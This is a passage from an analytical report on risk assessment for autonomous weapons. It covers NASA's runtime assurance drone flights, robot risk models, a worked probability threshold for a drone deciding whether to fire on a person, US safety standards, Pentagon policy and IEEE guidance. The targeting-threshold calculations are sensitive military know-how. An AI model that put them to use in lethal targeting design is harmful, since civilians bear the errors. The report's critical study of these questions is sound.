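Researchers at NASA have tried runtime risk assessment on real aircraft. Ancel, Moore and colleagues' *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* describes 115 flights between August 2021 and October 2023, most of them with an eight-motor drone. A separate computer on board monitored a commercial autopilot whose software nobody had proved reliable. During the first 61 flights, the computer only recorded what it would have done, but during the other 54 it could send commands to the autopilot.

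The computer had fixed responses to some hazards. It commanded the drone to hover if an obstacle was within 50 feet, to fly to an assigned landing place if the pilot's radio link failed, and to land immediately if the battery had less than 200 seconds of flight left. When several hazards occurred together, the most urgent response took priority, with an immediate landing first and hovering last.

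The computer handled the danger of losing control of the aircraft differently, by combining two estimates once a second. It estimated how likely a loss of control was from the wind and the condition of the motors and autopilot, and called anything below 1% "improbable" and anything from 50% up "frequent", with two grades in between. It also projected where the drone would hit the ground. It calculated the probability of a casualty from the number of people there, how many were indoors, the size of the area affected and the energy of the impact, and graded this probability from "minimal" to "catastrophic". A table then assigned a response to each pair of grades. For example, a "probable" loss of control with "minor" severity sent the drone to its assigned landing place.

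In flight 97, the computer made the drone hover twice because it had come too close to a building. Further along the route, the drone approached a dense crowd and a building at the same time, and the computer sent it to its assigned landing place. Finally, when the drone was in a narrow gap between two buildings and above an even denser crowd, the computer ordered it to land immediately. After each of these manoeuvres, the pilot took over and put the drone back on its route.

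The buildings and crowds existed only in the software. The researchers did not damage any motors, and they entered a constant strong wind as a setting so that a loss of control always counted as at least "probable". The flights therefore show that the software can trigger the intended manoeuvre on a real aircraft with little delay, but not that its casualty estimates are right. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that testing with virtual obstacles and crowds verified the design but did not fully validate it.

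In the casualty estimate, a soldier, a farmer and a child standing in the same field add equally to the severity, and NASA wants the drone to hit none of them. Whoever filled in the table had to make a value judgement about how much danger justifies giving up a flight. But the designers could be cautious, because an unnecessary landing usually causes a delay or at worst the loss of the drone. Holding fire can do much more harm if the person beside the lorry is about to launch a rocket.

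### From a crash to a wrong decision

Some work on household robots comes closer to the problem of targeting. In *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Voos and Ertle consider a robot that brings medicine to a patient. The robot can hurt the patient by bumping into them, which they call physical risk. It can also move gently but hand over the wrong medicine, which they call deliberative risk because the harm comes from the robot's decision.

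Voos and Ertle's robot uses Söffker's model to represent the world as a series of situations, and gives each situation a physical and a deliberative risk between 0 and 1. Voos and Ertle think establishing exact probabilities would take an enormous number of experiments, so they use rules with verbal grades such as "large" and "small". For example, when the robot's goal is to deliver a drug, the deliberative risk is large if it has no further information, but small if it has high confidence that it is holding the yellow box it was sent to fetch.

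An engineer could write the same pair of rules for a weapon. If the goal is to attack, the risk is large, and if the weapon also has high confidence that the target is a fighter, the risk is small. The difficulty is deciding how high that confidence must be. A designer can set a very demanding standard for the medicine robot, because it can ask the patient or a nurse when in doubt. The drone on the village road has lost its link and cannot ask anyone, and either of its possible mistakes may lead to deaths.

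In Ertle's thesis *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (2013), supervised by Söffker, a robot generates situations that its actions could lead to before it acts. It assesses the risk of each so that it can plan to avoid the dangerous ones. Ertle demonstrated this in simulations and in an experiment with a robot. The robot starts with rules about hazards written by people. Ertle warns that such rules may be incomplete, so he investigates ways for robots to learn more of them, including from human demonstrations.

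Incomplete rules would be a serious problem in a weapon. A programmer who has never heard of wedding guests firing rifles into the air will not write a rule about it, and the drone may then treat the guests as fighters. Learning from mistakes is acceptable for a household robot that breaks a plate, but not for a weapon whose mistakes involve shooting people.

To use runtime risk assessment in deciding whether to fire, engineers would have to add several things that NASA's drone lacks. The software would need a probability that the person is a fighter and a way to recognise surrender or serious wounds. It would also need estimates of what the attack would achieve and who else it might hurt, such as the children in the house. Finally, it would need a value weight, a number for how bad one outcome is considered relative to another. Engineers can, at least in principle, check the estimates against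 what happens, but they cannot determine the weight by testing.

### A threshold for firing

The village-road case needs only one such weight if the drone's only options are to fire or hold fire. Firing had the lower expected harm in that case whenever $p$, the probability that the person is a fighter, exceeded $C/(C+F)$. If killing a civilian is counted as $k$ times as bad as letting a fighter go, so that $C = kF$, this threshold becomes $k/(k+1)$.

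The rule $p > k/(k+1)$ is easier to grasp when written as odds, $p/(1-p) > k$. A drone with $k = 2$ fires only when the person is more than twice as likely to be a fighter as a civilian.

A classifier's advertised accuracy is not enough to determine the probability $p$. Suppose that 5% of the people who stand beside lorries on this road with long objects are fighters, and that the drone's classifier correctly flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians. About 71% of the people it flags are then fighters, because civilians outnumber fighters 19 to 1. Many people would guess a much higher figure from the error rates alone.

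Out of 10,000 such people, 500 are fighters and 9,500 are civilians. The classifier flags 475 of the fighters and 190 of the civilians, 665 people in all. The probability that a flagged person is a fighter is therefore

$$p = \frac{475}{475+190} \approx 0.71.$$

The result is low because civilians outnumber fighters nineteen to one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Raising only the value weight $k$ from 2 to 3 raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.75, and the drone holds fire instead of firing. The decision switches at $k = 2.5$, because 475 is 2.5 times 190.

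If every shot kills, a drone with $k = 2$ that encountered all 10,000 people would kill 475 fighters and 190 civilians. With $k = 3$, it would kill nobody, leaving all 500 fighters alive. An officer asked to choose between 2 and 3 on a settings screen might not realise that they are choosing between these outcomes.

A better sensor helps because it raises the value of $k$ at which the drone switches from firing to holding fire. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.5% of civilians and was otherwise the same, the drone would fire at any $k$ below 10. For it to fire at $k = 99$, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one civilian in 2,000. So two people who disagree about whether $k$ should be 2 or 3 might get the same behaviour from a drone with the better classifier, but their disagreement would still affect whether a drone with the first one fires.

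The drone could also wait and look again. If the second look also flagged the person, and its errors were independent of the first look's, the odds would rise from 2.5 to about 119 and $p$ would rise to 0.99. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a spade that resembles a rifle in one frame will probably resemble it in the next. A hundred more frames from the same angle may therefore add almost no information. If a designer multiplied the odds for every frame as if the errors were independent, the drone would calculate a $p$ close to 0 or 1 within a second and would often be wrong. Flying round to view the person from the other side should help more.

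### What the threshold leaves out

The 5% in the example is invented, and a real army might not have a much better estimate. If only 1% of such people are fighters, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is 0.32, and the drone holds fire even if it gives a civilian's death the same weight as a fighter's escape. If 20% are fighters, the probability is 0.92 and the drone fires at any $k$ up to almost 12. An intelligence officer's guess about the share of fighters in the village can therefore affect the decision as much as the value weight $k$.

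These guesses may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The true rate could fall at harvest time, when more farmers carry tools along the road. If an army records every man it kills as a fighter, its records will produce a high base rate, the drone will fire more readily, and the new deaths will seem to confirm that rate. The classifier's error rates may also be wrong, because they come from test images that may look nothing like this road in smoke or snow.

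The threshold also does not account for the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The drone with $k = 2$ fires at $p = 0.71$, even though a 29% chance that the person is a civilian is doubt in any ordinary sense. A designer could forbid the drone to fire when $p$ is below 0.95, whatever the value of $k$. For this one decision, that would be the same as setting $k$ to 19.

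But unlike a fixed minimum, a weight changes with the stakes. Suppose the drone starts with $k = 6$ and receives a report that a rocket crew is in the area. If letting a crew member escape counts as three times as bad as letting another fighter escape, $k$ falls to 2. The drone will now fire on weaker evidence about who the person is, because the person would be more dangerous if they were a fighter. The First Additional Protocol makes no exception to the presumption for important targets, and a fixed minimum would at least respect that.

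The calculation also leaves out proportionality, because it considers only the person on the road. An engineer could include the people in the house by adding $km$ to the cost of firing, where $m$ is the expected number of bystanders killed. With $k = 2$ and the original probability of 0.71, the drone would hold fire if $m$ exceeded 0.07, for example if there was more than a one-in-fourteen chance of killing one child.

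That is an improvement, but it's still not the legal test. A commander considers proportionality only after establishing that the target is lawful, and the law forbids an attack that fails either test. But in the sum, an empty house can make up for weak evidence that the person is a fighter. The sum also gives every fighter the same value unless somebody adjusts the weights, although killing a cook may bring much less military advantage than killing a member of a rocket crew.

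A more basic objection is that some outcomes may not be tradable against others at all. Any finite weight $k$ implies that some number of escaped fighters is as bad as one dead civilian. Someone who thinks no such number exists could set $k$ to infinity, but the threshold would then be 1, and since no sensor gives complete certainty, the drone would never fire. Some people would welcome that result, but the same standard would also stop every soldier from firing, and most people who believe in absolute rules against killing the innocent do not go that far.

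They could reply that the rule forbids knowingly killing an innocent person but allows for honest mistakes by somebody who has taken proper care. This seems a reasonable description of a soldier who looks carefully, waits as long as he can and is still wrong, but it fits the drone less well. If the person who sets $k$ to 2 knows the base rate and the classifier's error rates, they can work out beforehand that the drone will kill about 190 civilians for every 10,000 such people it encounters. It is hard to call all those deaths honest mistakes, even though nobody knows beforehand which civilians will die.

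## Risk judged by people before a weapon is approved

People have to decide whether to allow a drone before it compares a probability with a threshold in flight. Unlike a drone with a jammed link, they can run tests, ask for advice and take months to decide. But they have to judge how the drone will behave over thousands of flights, in places most of them will never see.

### The American safety standard

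American weapons programmes assess hazards using the Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers list what could go wrong with a system, then grade each possible accident by severity and probability. They use a table to convert each pair of grades into a level of risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
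| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, cause significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. "Improbable" generally means a chance below one in a million.

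The severity scale therefore has no grade above a single death. A drone that might kill one farmer and a bomb that might kill eighty children in a school get the same grade if the accidents are equally likely. This matters a lot when choosing a weapon, though it matters little for preventing accidents in a workshop, where nobody has to choose between two such outcomes.

The probability grades have a different problem, because the standard describes each one both for a single item and for a whole fleet. Suppose that one flight in a hundred of a single-use drone kills a civilian by mistake. For one drone, this is "unlikely, but possible", which makes the risk serious. An army that uses 10,000 drones should expect to kill about 100 civilians. For a fleet, that is at least "frequently", which makes the risk high. An engineer who considers only the single drone will underrate the danger to civilians.

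The standard's larger limitation is that it defines a mishap, its word for an accident, as an event that results in *unintentional* death, injury or damage. A missile falling off its rack clearly fits this definition. It is much less clear whether the definition covers a drone that works exactly as designed and kills a farmer because his spade looked like a rifle. Nobody wanted to kill the farmer, but a person chose to let the drone fire on that evidence. Civilian deaths that a commander foresees and accepts as proportionate fit the definition even less well.

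The Pentagon partly addressed this in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes, including a definition of civilian harm that covers casualties from military operations. Programmes must now identify any requirements to reduce civilian harm that apply to their weapon. The Pentagon also wanted safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch or adjust the size of the explosion. Hales lists no change to the risk table, so it still has no separate grade for killing someone whom the law protects.

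The standard usefully ranks remedies for hazards. Engineers should design a hazard out if they can, and otherwise reduce it by design or add protective devices. Warnings come next, followed by signs, procedures and training. If an accident could kill, the standard advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone. For example, an order telling crews not to send the drone near villages is a procedure, while software that disarms the drone outside a boundary on the map is a protective device that keeps working when a crew is tired or careless.

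The standard also requires an official to accept each known risk before the programme exposes people to it, and a "user representative" must first concur if the risk is serious or high. When a weapon goes into service, this representative speaks for the forces that will use it, but nobody represents the villagers.

In 2024, a Pentagon working group was still considering whether to revise or replace the standard, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to it in safety rules issued on 1 May.

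### Villagers who never agreed to the risk

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) consider the people whom the American standard leaves out. They define risk as the probability of harm and point out that, while people usually aim to reduce risk, each side in a war wants to increase the other's. They judge whether a military robot's risk is acceptable by asking whether the people at risk consent, whether they know what they are consenting to, who they are, how serious the harm would be and how probable it is.

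Consent matters because people object more to a risk that others impose on them than to one they choose. Lin and colleagues give the example of passive smoking, which is more objectionable than smoking even if the danger is smaller. Villagers living under drones are in a similar position, because no army asked for their consent and many of them cannot leave.

Lin and colleagues spend most of their discussion of consent on Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody could be held responsible for a robot's war crimes. They reply that a robot should have what they call a "slave morality", meaning that it may choose and even learn the means to its goals but cannot change the goals or the law of war in its programming. The robot is then a tool, they argue, and the commander who deploys it is to blame for what it does, unless a programmer or manufacturer caused a fault that the commander did not know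 about. They conclude that only the chain of command voluntarily consents to the risk.

If a commander accepts responsibility for a farmer's death, that may settle who is to blame, but it does not mean the farmer agreed to the risk. The commander cannot consent for the farmer, just as a smoker cannot consent to secondhand smoke for the person at the next table.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the morality of deploying military robots does not depend on informed consent. They argue that the law of war gives civilians no right to know how much danger they are in and requires attackers only to try to keep collateral damage low. They also suggest that explaining the danger to an enemy's civilians could look like an act of terrorism.

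Armies could never fight if they first needed every villager's signed consent. But attackers must give warning where they can, so what civilians know has some legal relevance. It can also help them avoid harm. A farmer who knows that a drone treats long objects beside lorries as suspicious can leave his spade at home. The enemy can use the same information, so an army will usually want to keep it secret, which leaves villagers exposed to a danger they could have reduced.

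Lin and colleagues give more weight to who is affected. Soldiers broadly understand that their work is dangerous, while civilians have no duty to bear the same risks. A robot should therefore pose no greater risk of collateral damage than human soldiers do. Lin and colleagues also compare robots with human soldiers on the seriousness of the harm. For the villagers the harm is death, so the risk assessment depends almost entirely on how probable that is and who estimates the probability.

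They consider three ways of deciding when a risk is too high. They reject leaving the decision to each soldier's judgement, partly because civilians bear the risk involuntarily. They find it little better to rely on what a reasonable member of the community would think, since a robot may not be able to apply that standard in the field. They prefer evidence and expert testimony, and at one point also suggest surveying what Americans have believed about acceptable risk. Most of those surveyed would not live under the drones, and people in the village might answer very differently.

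Lin and colleagues describe a "first-generation problem", in which the most convincing evidence that a robot is too dangerous is the harm done by the first ones. They propose long, realistic testing that starts in places without people and allows possible contact with civilians only at the end. They consider deployment clearly acceptable once tests indicate that the robot's mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's.

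This could take millions of trials. If a drone has an error rate $r$ and the trials are independent, its chance of making no mistakes in $n$ trials is $(1-r)^n$. For $r = 0.01$, this chance falls below 5% at 299 trials, so a tester who sees 300 trials without a mistake can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. The tester would need about three million trials without a mistake to be as confident that the rate is below one in a million, the limit for "improbable" in the American standard. The trials would also have to resemble conditions in the village, including the presence of farmers with spades.

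Comparing a weapon with a typical soldier is a reasonable minimum test, but it leaves out how often the weapon attacks. Suppose soldiers kill a civilian in 4% of attacks and a drone does so in 2%. The drone passes the test, but if the army then attacks three times as often because it no longer risks its own people, it kills 50% more civilians than before. An average can also hide a change in who dies. A drone might make fewer mistakes overall but more mistakes about people who carry tools, as nearly everyone in a farming village does.

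### Thresholds set by deliberation

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues (2025) want governments to use a common method for judging these weapons. They adapt it from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, because climate change and autonomous weapons both involve many interacting factors.

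Their method divides the sources of risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. A hazard is anything that could do harm, such as poor target recognition or a large warhead. Exposure is who and what the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to harm, and response is the measures that reduce the danger. On the village road, the hazard is software that confuses spades with rifles, and the farmer and the family in the house are exposed. The farmer is vulnerable because he has to work in his fields at harvest time and cannot afford to move away. A remote off switch is a response that fails once the enemy has jammed the link, but a limit on flying time still works.

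Vulnerability is the most useful addition. The American standard grades an accident by the damage it could do, without considering how well the victims can protect themselves. Blanchard and colleagues count people with disabilities, people too poor to relocate and people who depend on medical devices that an attack might disrupt among the vulnerable. They also cite research on harms that drones can do without firing. In Afghanistan and Pakistan, some children stopped going to school, and stress from the constant threat was linked to miscarriages.

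The method also covers dangers outside the weapon, such as political pressure to field it before testing it properly. Regulation can also do harm if it blocks a weapon that would have complied with the law better than existing ones.

Regulators then place each weapon in a matrix with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. In Blanchard and colleagues' illustrative version, a major harm is a low risk if its likelihood is below 20%, high between 20% and 60%, and extreme above that. A serious harm, one level down, is a negligible risk below 20% and a high risk above it.

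These bands are far too wide for judging the risk of killing people by mistake. Under MIL-STD-882E, a possible death is at least a medium risk even if its chance is below one in a million, whereas Blanchard and colleagues' table would count a weapon with a 19% chance of major harm as low-risk. The two tables may not measure the same thing, because Blanchard and colleagues do not define "major" as a number of deaths or say whether the likelihood refers to one attack or a whole war. They call their table a starting point, and a regulator would have to settle both matters before using it.

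They suggest a good way to handle weak evidence, borrowed from the risk researcher Terje Aven. If the knowledge behind an estimate is poor, regulators can treat the event as more likely than estimated. For example, if a mistaken attack has an estimated likelihood below 20%, but the estimate comes only from simulations, regulators could move it up a likelihood band. If the harm is major, its risk would rise from low to high. This gives developers a reason to run better tests, since good evidence would lead to a lower risk rating.

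The matrix gives the size of a risk but not how much risk people should accept. Blanchard and colleagues call the latter risk appetite, and they propose that armed forces, civilians, humanitarian organisations and others settle it in a forum that all of them regard as legitimate. To structure the discussion, they use a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

$$W_{x,y} = \frac{I_x \cdot W_x}{C_y \cdot W_y}$$

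Here $I_x$ is how badly a weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and $C_y$ is how important a competing interest, such as national security, is to satisfy in the situation. $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the weights the community gives to the principle and the interest in general. A high result favours protecting the principle, so the community should tolerate little risk from the weapon, while a low result favours using the weapon.

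In an invented example, the interference is 4, the importance is 2 and the two general weights are equal. The result is 2, which favours restricting the weapon. A government at war might put the importance at 16, which would give 0.25 and favour using the same drone on the same road. Blanchard and colleagues decline to give numbers because nobody has agreed on the risk levels and any figures could seem arbitrary. The formula makes it easier to see where people disagree, much as a value weight does in flight, but it cannot resolve the disagreement.

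Blanchard and colleagues admit that it is hard to say who the global community is. A national regulator deals with a known population that has a parliament and courts, but an autonomous weapon may be built in one country, launched by a second and used over a third. If villagers in the third country would accept one mistaken killing in a million flights and the army launching the weapon would accept one in a hundred, an average of the two figures would represent neither group. A forum set up to decide the acceptable risk would need a rule about whose refusal counts, and the states that own the most weapons are likely to have the most influence over that rule.

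The method also leaves out culture and politics, which Blanchard and colleagues consider too complex to include. It still depends on culture because, they say, a community's risk tolerance reflects its cultural habits as well as its values and goals. They illustrate the values with the law of war and just war theory, the largely Western tradition of thought about when and how to fight. They allow for other principles, but anyone who wanted Confucian or Islamic ideas to affect the threshold would have to add them.

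### A forbidden killing as a cost

A lawyer could object that the whole approach misrepresents the law. The principle of distinction forbids an army to aim an attack at a civilian, however much it would gain. Proportionality does involve weighing, but only for attacks on lawful targets. The formula treats distinction as one principle to weigh against security, so a large enough military need will outweigh it. Blanchard and colleagues say that a community may sacrifice such a principle to some extent "but never eliminate it". That limit could still allow an attack on an individual civilian.

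Defenders of risk assessment can reply that a review board decides whether to allow a device that will sometimes make mistakes, not whether to kill a particular civilian. Conscripts with rifles also make mistakes, and a rule against any risk of killing a civilian would forbid using them too. Someone has to decide how many mistakes are too many, and it seems better to do so openly in a table than to leave it to a general's intuition.

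The reply is convincing for rare faults that a careful maker has tried to prevent. It is much weaker when the board knows that a weapon will regularly select civilians as targets, as with the drone with $k = 2$ in the earlier calculation. Calling those deaths a residual risk would hide that somebody had accepted them.

It would be better to apply the prohibitions first. A board would reject any weapon that its users cannot direct at lawful targets in the intended setting, then use a matrix to compare the rest. Blanchard and colleagues include complete prohibition as a possible outcome, but in their method it results from the weighing, so a strong enough military interest could prevent it.

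### From method to approval

Australia's 2020 method for ethical AI in defence is closer to ordinary project management. It gives developers a checklist and a risk matrix in which they record each ethical issue, what they will do about it, who is responsible and the deadline. Larger projects also need a plan for legal and ethical assurance. *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2024), by a 36-year veteran of the American military, proposes sorting military AI into five tiers of risk. The scheme centres on AI assurance, which combines testing with principles for responsible AI.

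The Australian method makes it harder to forget an ethical problem, because a named person has to deal with it. But a team can fill in every row and still build a drone that mistakes spades for rifles. The five-tier scheme depends more on tests, which could reveal that fault, though somebody must still decide how many failures are acceptable. Work on such methods continues at PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, whose project *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons* is due to run until June 2028.

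The US defence research agency DARPA funds benchmarks through its ASIMOV programme to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons. One contractor, CoVar, set out to represent a scenario and the commander's intentions as a graph and calculate an ethical difficulty score from the graph.

Such a score could help a review board choose its tests. An attack on a warship far out at sea should score low and the village road high, and a weapon that has passed only the warship test should not be used on the road. But the score must itself be checked, most likely against the ratings of people who have studied the same scenarios. American officers and Afghan farmers might rate them differently, so even a precise score could depend on whom the researchers asked.

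The main American rule for approving these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. According to NDIA slides, autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators maintain judgement over the use of force. The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, and a deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

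American policy around the directive was changing quickly in 2026. On 1 July, the Pentagon announced a single manager for unmanned systems, a post that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). Later that month, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the department should update its definitions rather than replace them. In September, Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A new manager or command does not in itself change the review that the directive requires, but it adds officials whose job is to get such weapons into use.

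A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how this affects risk assessment. It covers weapons against drones, including autonomous ones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Reviewers should complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Some details may have changed, because *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had issued a corrected version.

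Delaying approval puts soldiers' lives at risk, and a weapon aimed at drones mostly threatens machines. The rule on repeated reviews needs more care, because a gun tested at a desert base may be dangerous beside a town, where missed shots and wreckage fall on houses. The residents' safety may therefore depend on whether a new location counts as a material change.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that current AI systems were not reliable enough. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* also lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of AI-powered weapons. However, an objection based on reliability no longer applies once test results are good enough. It also binds only the company that makes it, so the builders of the drone that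 struck Zaporizhzhia did not need Anthropic's permission.

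## The IEEE's ethics guidance on autonomous weapons

A professional association can influence many more engineers than one company's refusal of a contract can. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the world's largest association of technical professionals, with over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries, according to the *Executive Summary* of its second ethics report. It issues technical standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. The IEEE published three versions of its main guidance on the ethics of AI, *Ethically Aligned Design*, between 2016 and 2019.

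Two chapters of the IEEE's guidance are most relevant to this report. The 2016 chapter "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems" recommends human control over each attack. A 2017 chapter on classical ethics recommends that engineers look beyond Western ethics. Neither chapter recommends building non-Western values into a weapon.

### Who wrote the guidance

More than a hundred experts, working in committees, wrote the first version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) and released it for public discussion. The IEEE reports that it received over 200 pages of comments. The second version, which also covered autonomous weapons, appeared on 12 December 2017. Two contributors, Calvo and Peters (2017), wrote in *Engineers, philosophers and sociologists release ethical design guidelines for future technology* that 250 people from six continents had worked on it for a year. The IEEE invited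 comments again and published them in *EADv2 Feedback*, changing only the font and spacing. About 1,000 people contributed to the third version, called the First Edition, according to Koditschek (2021) in *Toward Roboticists' Ethics for Robots' Design and Use*.

The guidance is not binding. The First Edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* opens with a notice that its views are those of the authors and not necessarily official IEEE policy. The committees behind the earlier versions call their proposals "candidate recommendations", and an engineer can ignore them without breaching any IEEE standard. The weapons committee uses much stronger language than this status suggests, calling some weapons unethical and saying that governments should prohibit others. This condemnation of autonomous weapons comes from a discussion draft by a committee that the IEEE convened, not from the IEEE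 itself.

Some of the guidance could gain more authority later, because the IEEE expected to use parts of it in writing standards. By the end of 2016, it had approved three related projects, on handling ethical concerns during design, on transparency and on data privacy.

### Human control over each attack

The main demand of the IEEE's weapons committee is meaningful human control over individual attacks. The committee considers it unethical to design autonomous weapons for use against people. It requires a human operator to control how any weapon meant for use against people selects and attacks targets, for instance through a hardware interlock, a circuit that keeps the weapon from firing until someone gives permission. The committee allows defensive autonomous weapons against objects, provided a commander is present and knows what is happening on the ground.

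This gives a simple answer in the village-road case. The potential target is a person and jamming has cut off the operator, so the drone must not fire, however high its confidence estimate that the person is a fighter. Nobody has to choose a value weight $k$. The drawback is that a real rocket crew can drive away even if the drone has identified it correctly.

Russia's V2U clearly fails the test, since its later versions had no hardware through which an operator could control them. Guns that shoot down missiles are harder to judge. They seem to pass because they are defensive weapons used against objects, but the committee points out that systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome detect and fire within seconds, which leaves operators little to do except switch them off. Operators therefore have hardly any control over individual attacks. The committee seems to accept this because a mistake about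 an incoming shell is usually less serious than a mistake about a person, though such a gun could also fire at an aircraft with people on board.

The committee also treats "appropriate human judgment", "effective human control" and "meaningful human control" as roughly the same thing. That is a mistake, because American policy calls for human judgment but still allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

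The committee is more careful about the phrase "in the loop", which people use for a weapon that needs an operator's permission to fire. It asks how long permission should last. A delay of less than a second is probably acceptable, but after several minutes the situation may have changed. It is also often unclear whether permission covers one shot or lets the weapon keep attacking the target indefinitely.

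An invented example shows how an engineer could approach the first question. Suppose the road is empty when the operator gives permission, and people arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that somebody has arrived after $t$ minutes is

$$1-e^{-t/10}.$$

This chance is about 0.2% after one second and 39% after five minutes. An army that accepts a 1% chance could make permissions expire after six seconds. On a street where somebody arrives every minute, they would have to expire after 0.6 seconds. No single time limit suits both places, and choosing 1% is a value judgement.

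An expiry time would limit a drone like the Bumblebee, which can finish its attack after losing its link. If the permission expired after six seconds, the drone would have to break off whenever the rest of the flight took longer, and the enemy could defeat most attacks by jamming the link. The committee's demand for control over each attack is therefore easiest to meet when the link works, which is also when an army needs autonomy least.

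The committee recommends using "autonomy" only to mean that people have delegated decisions to a machine. It compares this with a chess program, whose programmers have not worked out a move for every position. A weapon might have this autonomy when searching for targets but not when choosing which to attack. This is useful for describing the Bumblebee because it distinguishes the pilot's choice of building from the software's control of the final approach.

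### Records of who gave the order

The IEEE committee recommends logs that identify the user and record what they authorised, to keep people accountable. It also wants operators to be able to question the system about its goals, reasons and constraints, so that operators can fairly be blamed for what it does. Arkin's responsibility advisor has a similar purpose, but it requires operators to have most of this understanding before the mission, while the committee also wants them to have it during use.

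A log can prove that an operator approved an attack without showing that they had a real chance to refuse it. If a system requests permission every ten seconds and the operator always agrees, their control is nearly worthless even though the record is complete. The army could then use the log mainly to blame the operator. The committee partly anticipates this by asking for interfaces that give the operator a good understanding of the situation, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

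Following Gubrud and Altmann (2013), the committee wants the signals that authorise attacks to be stored in tamper-proof equipment whose design outsiders can audit. It adds that the hardware enforcing human permission should be part of the hardware that runs the weapon. If the two were separate, an army could make the weapon fully autonomous by removing the hardware that enforces permission. A safeguard built into the weapon's hardware would be harder to undo than the prohibitions in Arkin's governor, which exist only in software.

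A single-use drone destroys its own computer, and any log stored on it, when it hits the target. The launch crew could keep a record of their order, but details of the last seconds would survive only if the drone transmitted them before impact, and jamming could block the transmission.

The committee also wants marks inside and outside each weapon, and in its software, to identify who deployed it. It worries that unmarked autonomous weapons are well suited to secret attacks. Marks would help investigators who examine wreckage, as Ukrainian experts did in Zaporizhzhia. But a state planning a secret attack has a strong reason to leave them off, so the requirement would work best for armed forces that already expect to answer for their attacks.

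### Predictability and testing

Simulations may leave out situations that a weapon will encounter in use, especially if the weapon learns. The committee adds that nobody can accurately model an opponent's systems or how the opponent will adapt. An enemy who discovers that a drone ignores people carrying umbrellas will give umbrellas to its soldiers, and earlier tests will then be of little use in predicting how the drone performs.

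The IEEE committee recommends making the whole combination of user, weapon and surroundings as predictable as possible. This is better than asking whether the weapon alone is predictable, since a drone that is reliable against ships at sea might be unreliable in a village. But the committee does not say how to measure predictability or how much is enough. It relies largely on keeping a well-informed person in the loop, which does not work when a drone has lost contact.

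The committee also notes that no standards existed for verifying that an autonomous weapon complies with law and ethics. It proposes a common set of tests, with humanitarian organisations helping to write the requirements. Such tests could measure how often a missile fails to recognise a red cross, but to test proportionality, the testers would first have to choose whose answer counts as correct.

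### Many weapons in many hands

Much of the IEEE committee's case against autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons recognised every target perfectly. A ruler who wants to commit a massacre with soldiers needs many people, and some may refuse. Autonomous weapons remove that limit, because the number of weapons in an attack no longer depends on the number of people available to manage them. The committee warns that this could turn them into scalable weapons of mass destruction. It imagines a warlord using them to attack members of another tribe, identified by their Facebook posts, phones, DNA or appearance, and better recognition would make such a massacre easier.

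This is a serious objection to Arkin's case for ethical weapons. His governor might prevent many errors by an army that wants to obey the law, but the same advances in sensors and target recognition would also help an army that does not.

To limit proliferation, the committee says makers must know their customers, consider likely misuse and design weapons that resist tampering. It also suggests research on cryptographic authorisation, so that a stolen weapon would not work without the right digital keys. These duties could restrain a company selling finished weapons, but they would do less to limit the spread of drones that run on cheap computers, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia.

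Autonomous weapons also act so fast that, if two sides' weapons react to each other, a conflict could escalate before people on either side understand what is happening. The committee compares this with a flash crash, like the one in 2010 when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. It suggests limits on ammunition and on how many weapons operate together, as well as "circuit breakers", named after the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

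A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but in a war each side would have to trust the other to stop too, and would fear an attack during the pause. Limiting ammunition is more practical because an army can do it without anyone else's agreement, though having less ammunition may put it at a disadvantage.

### Engineers' duties

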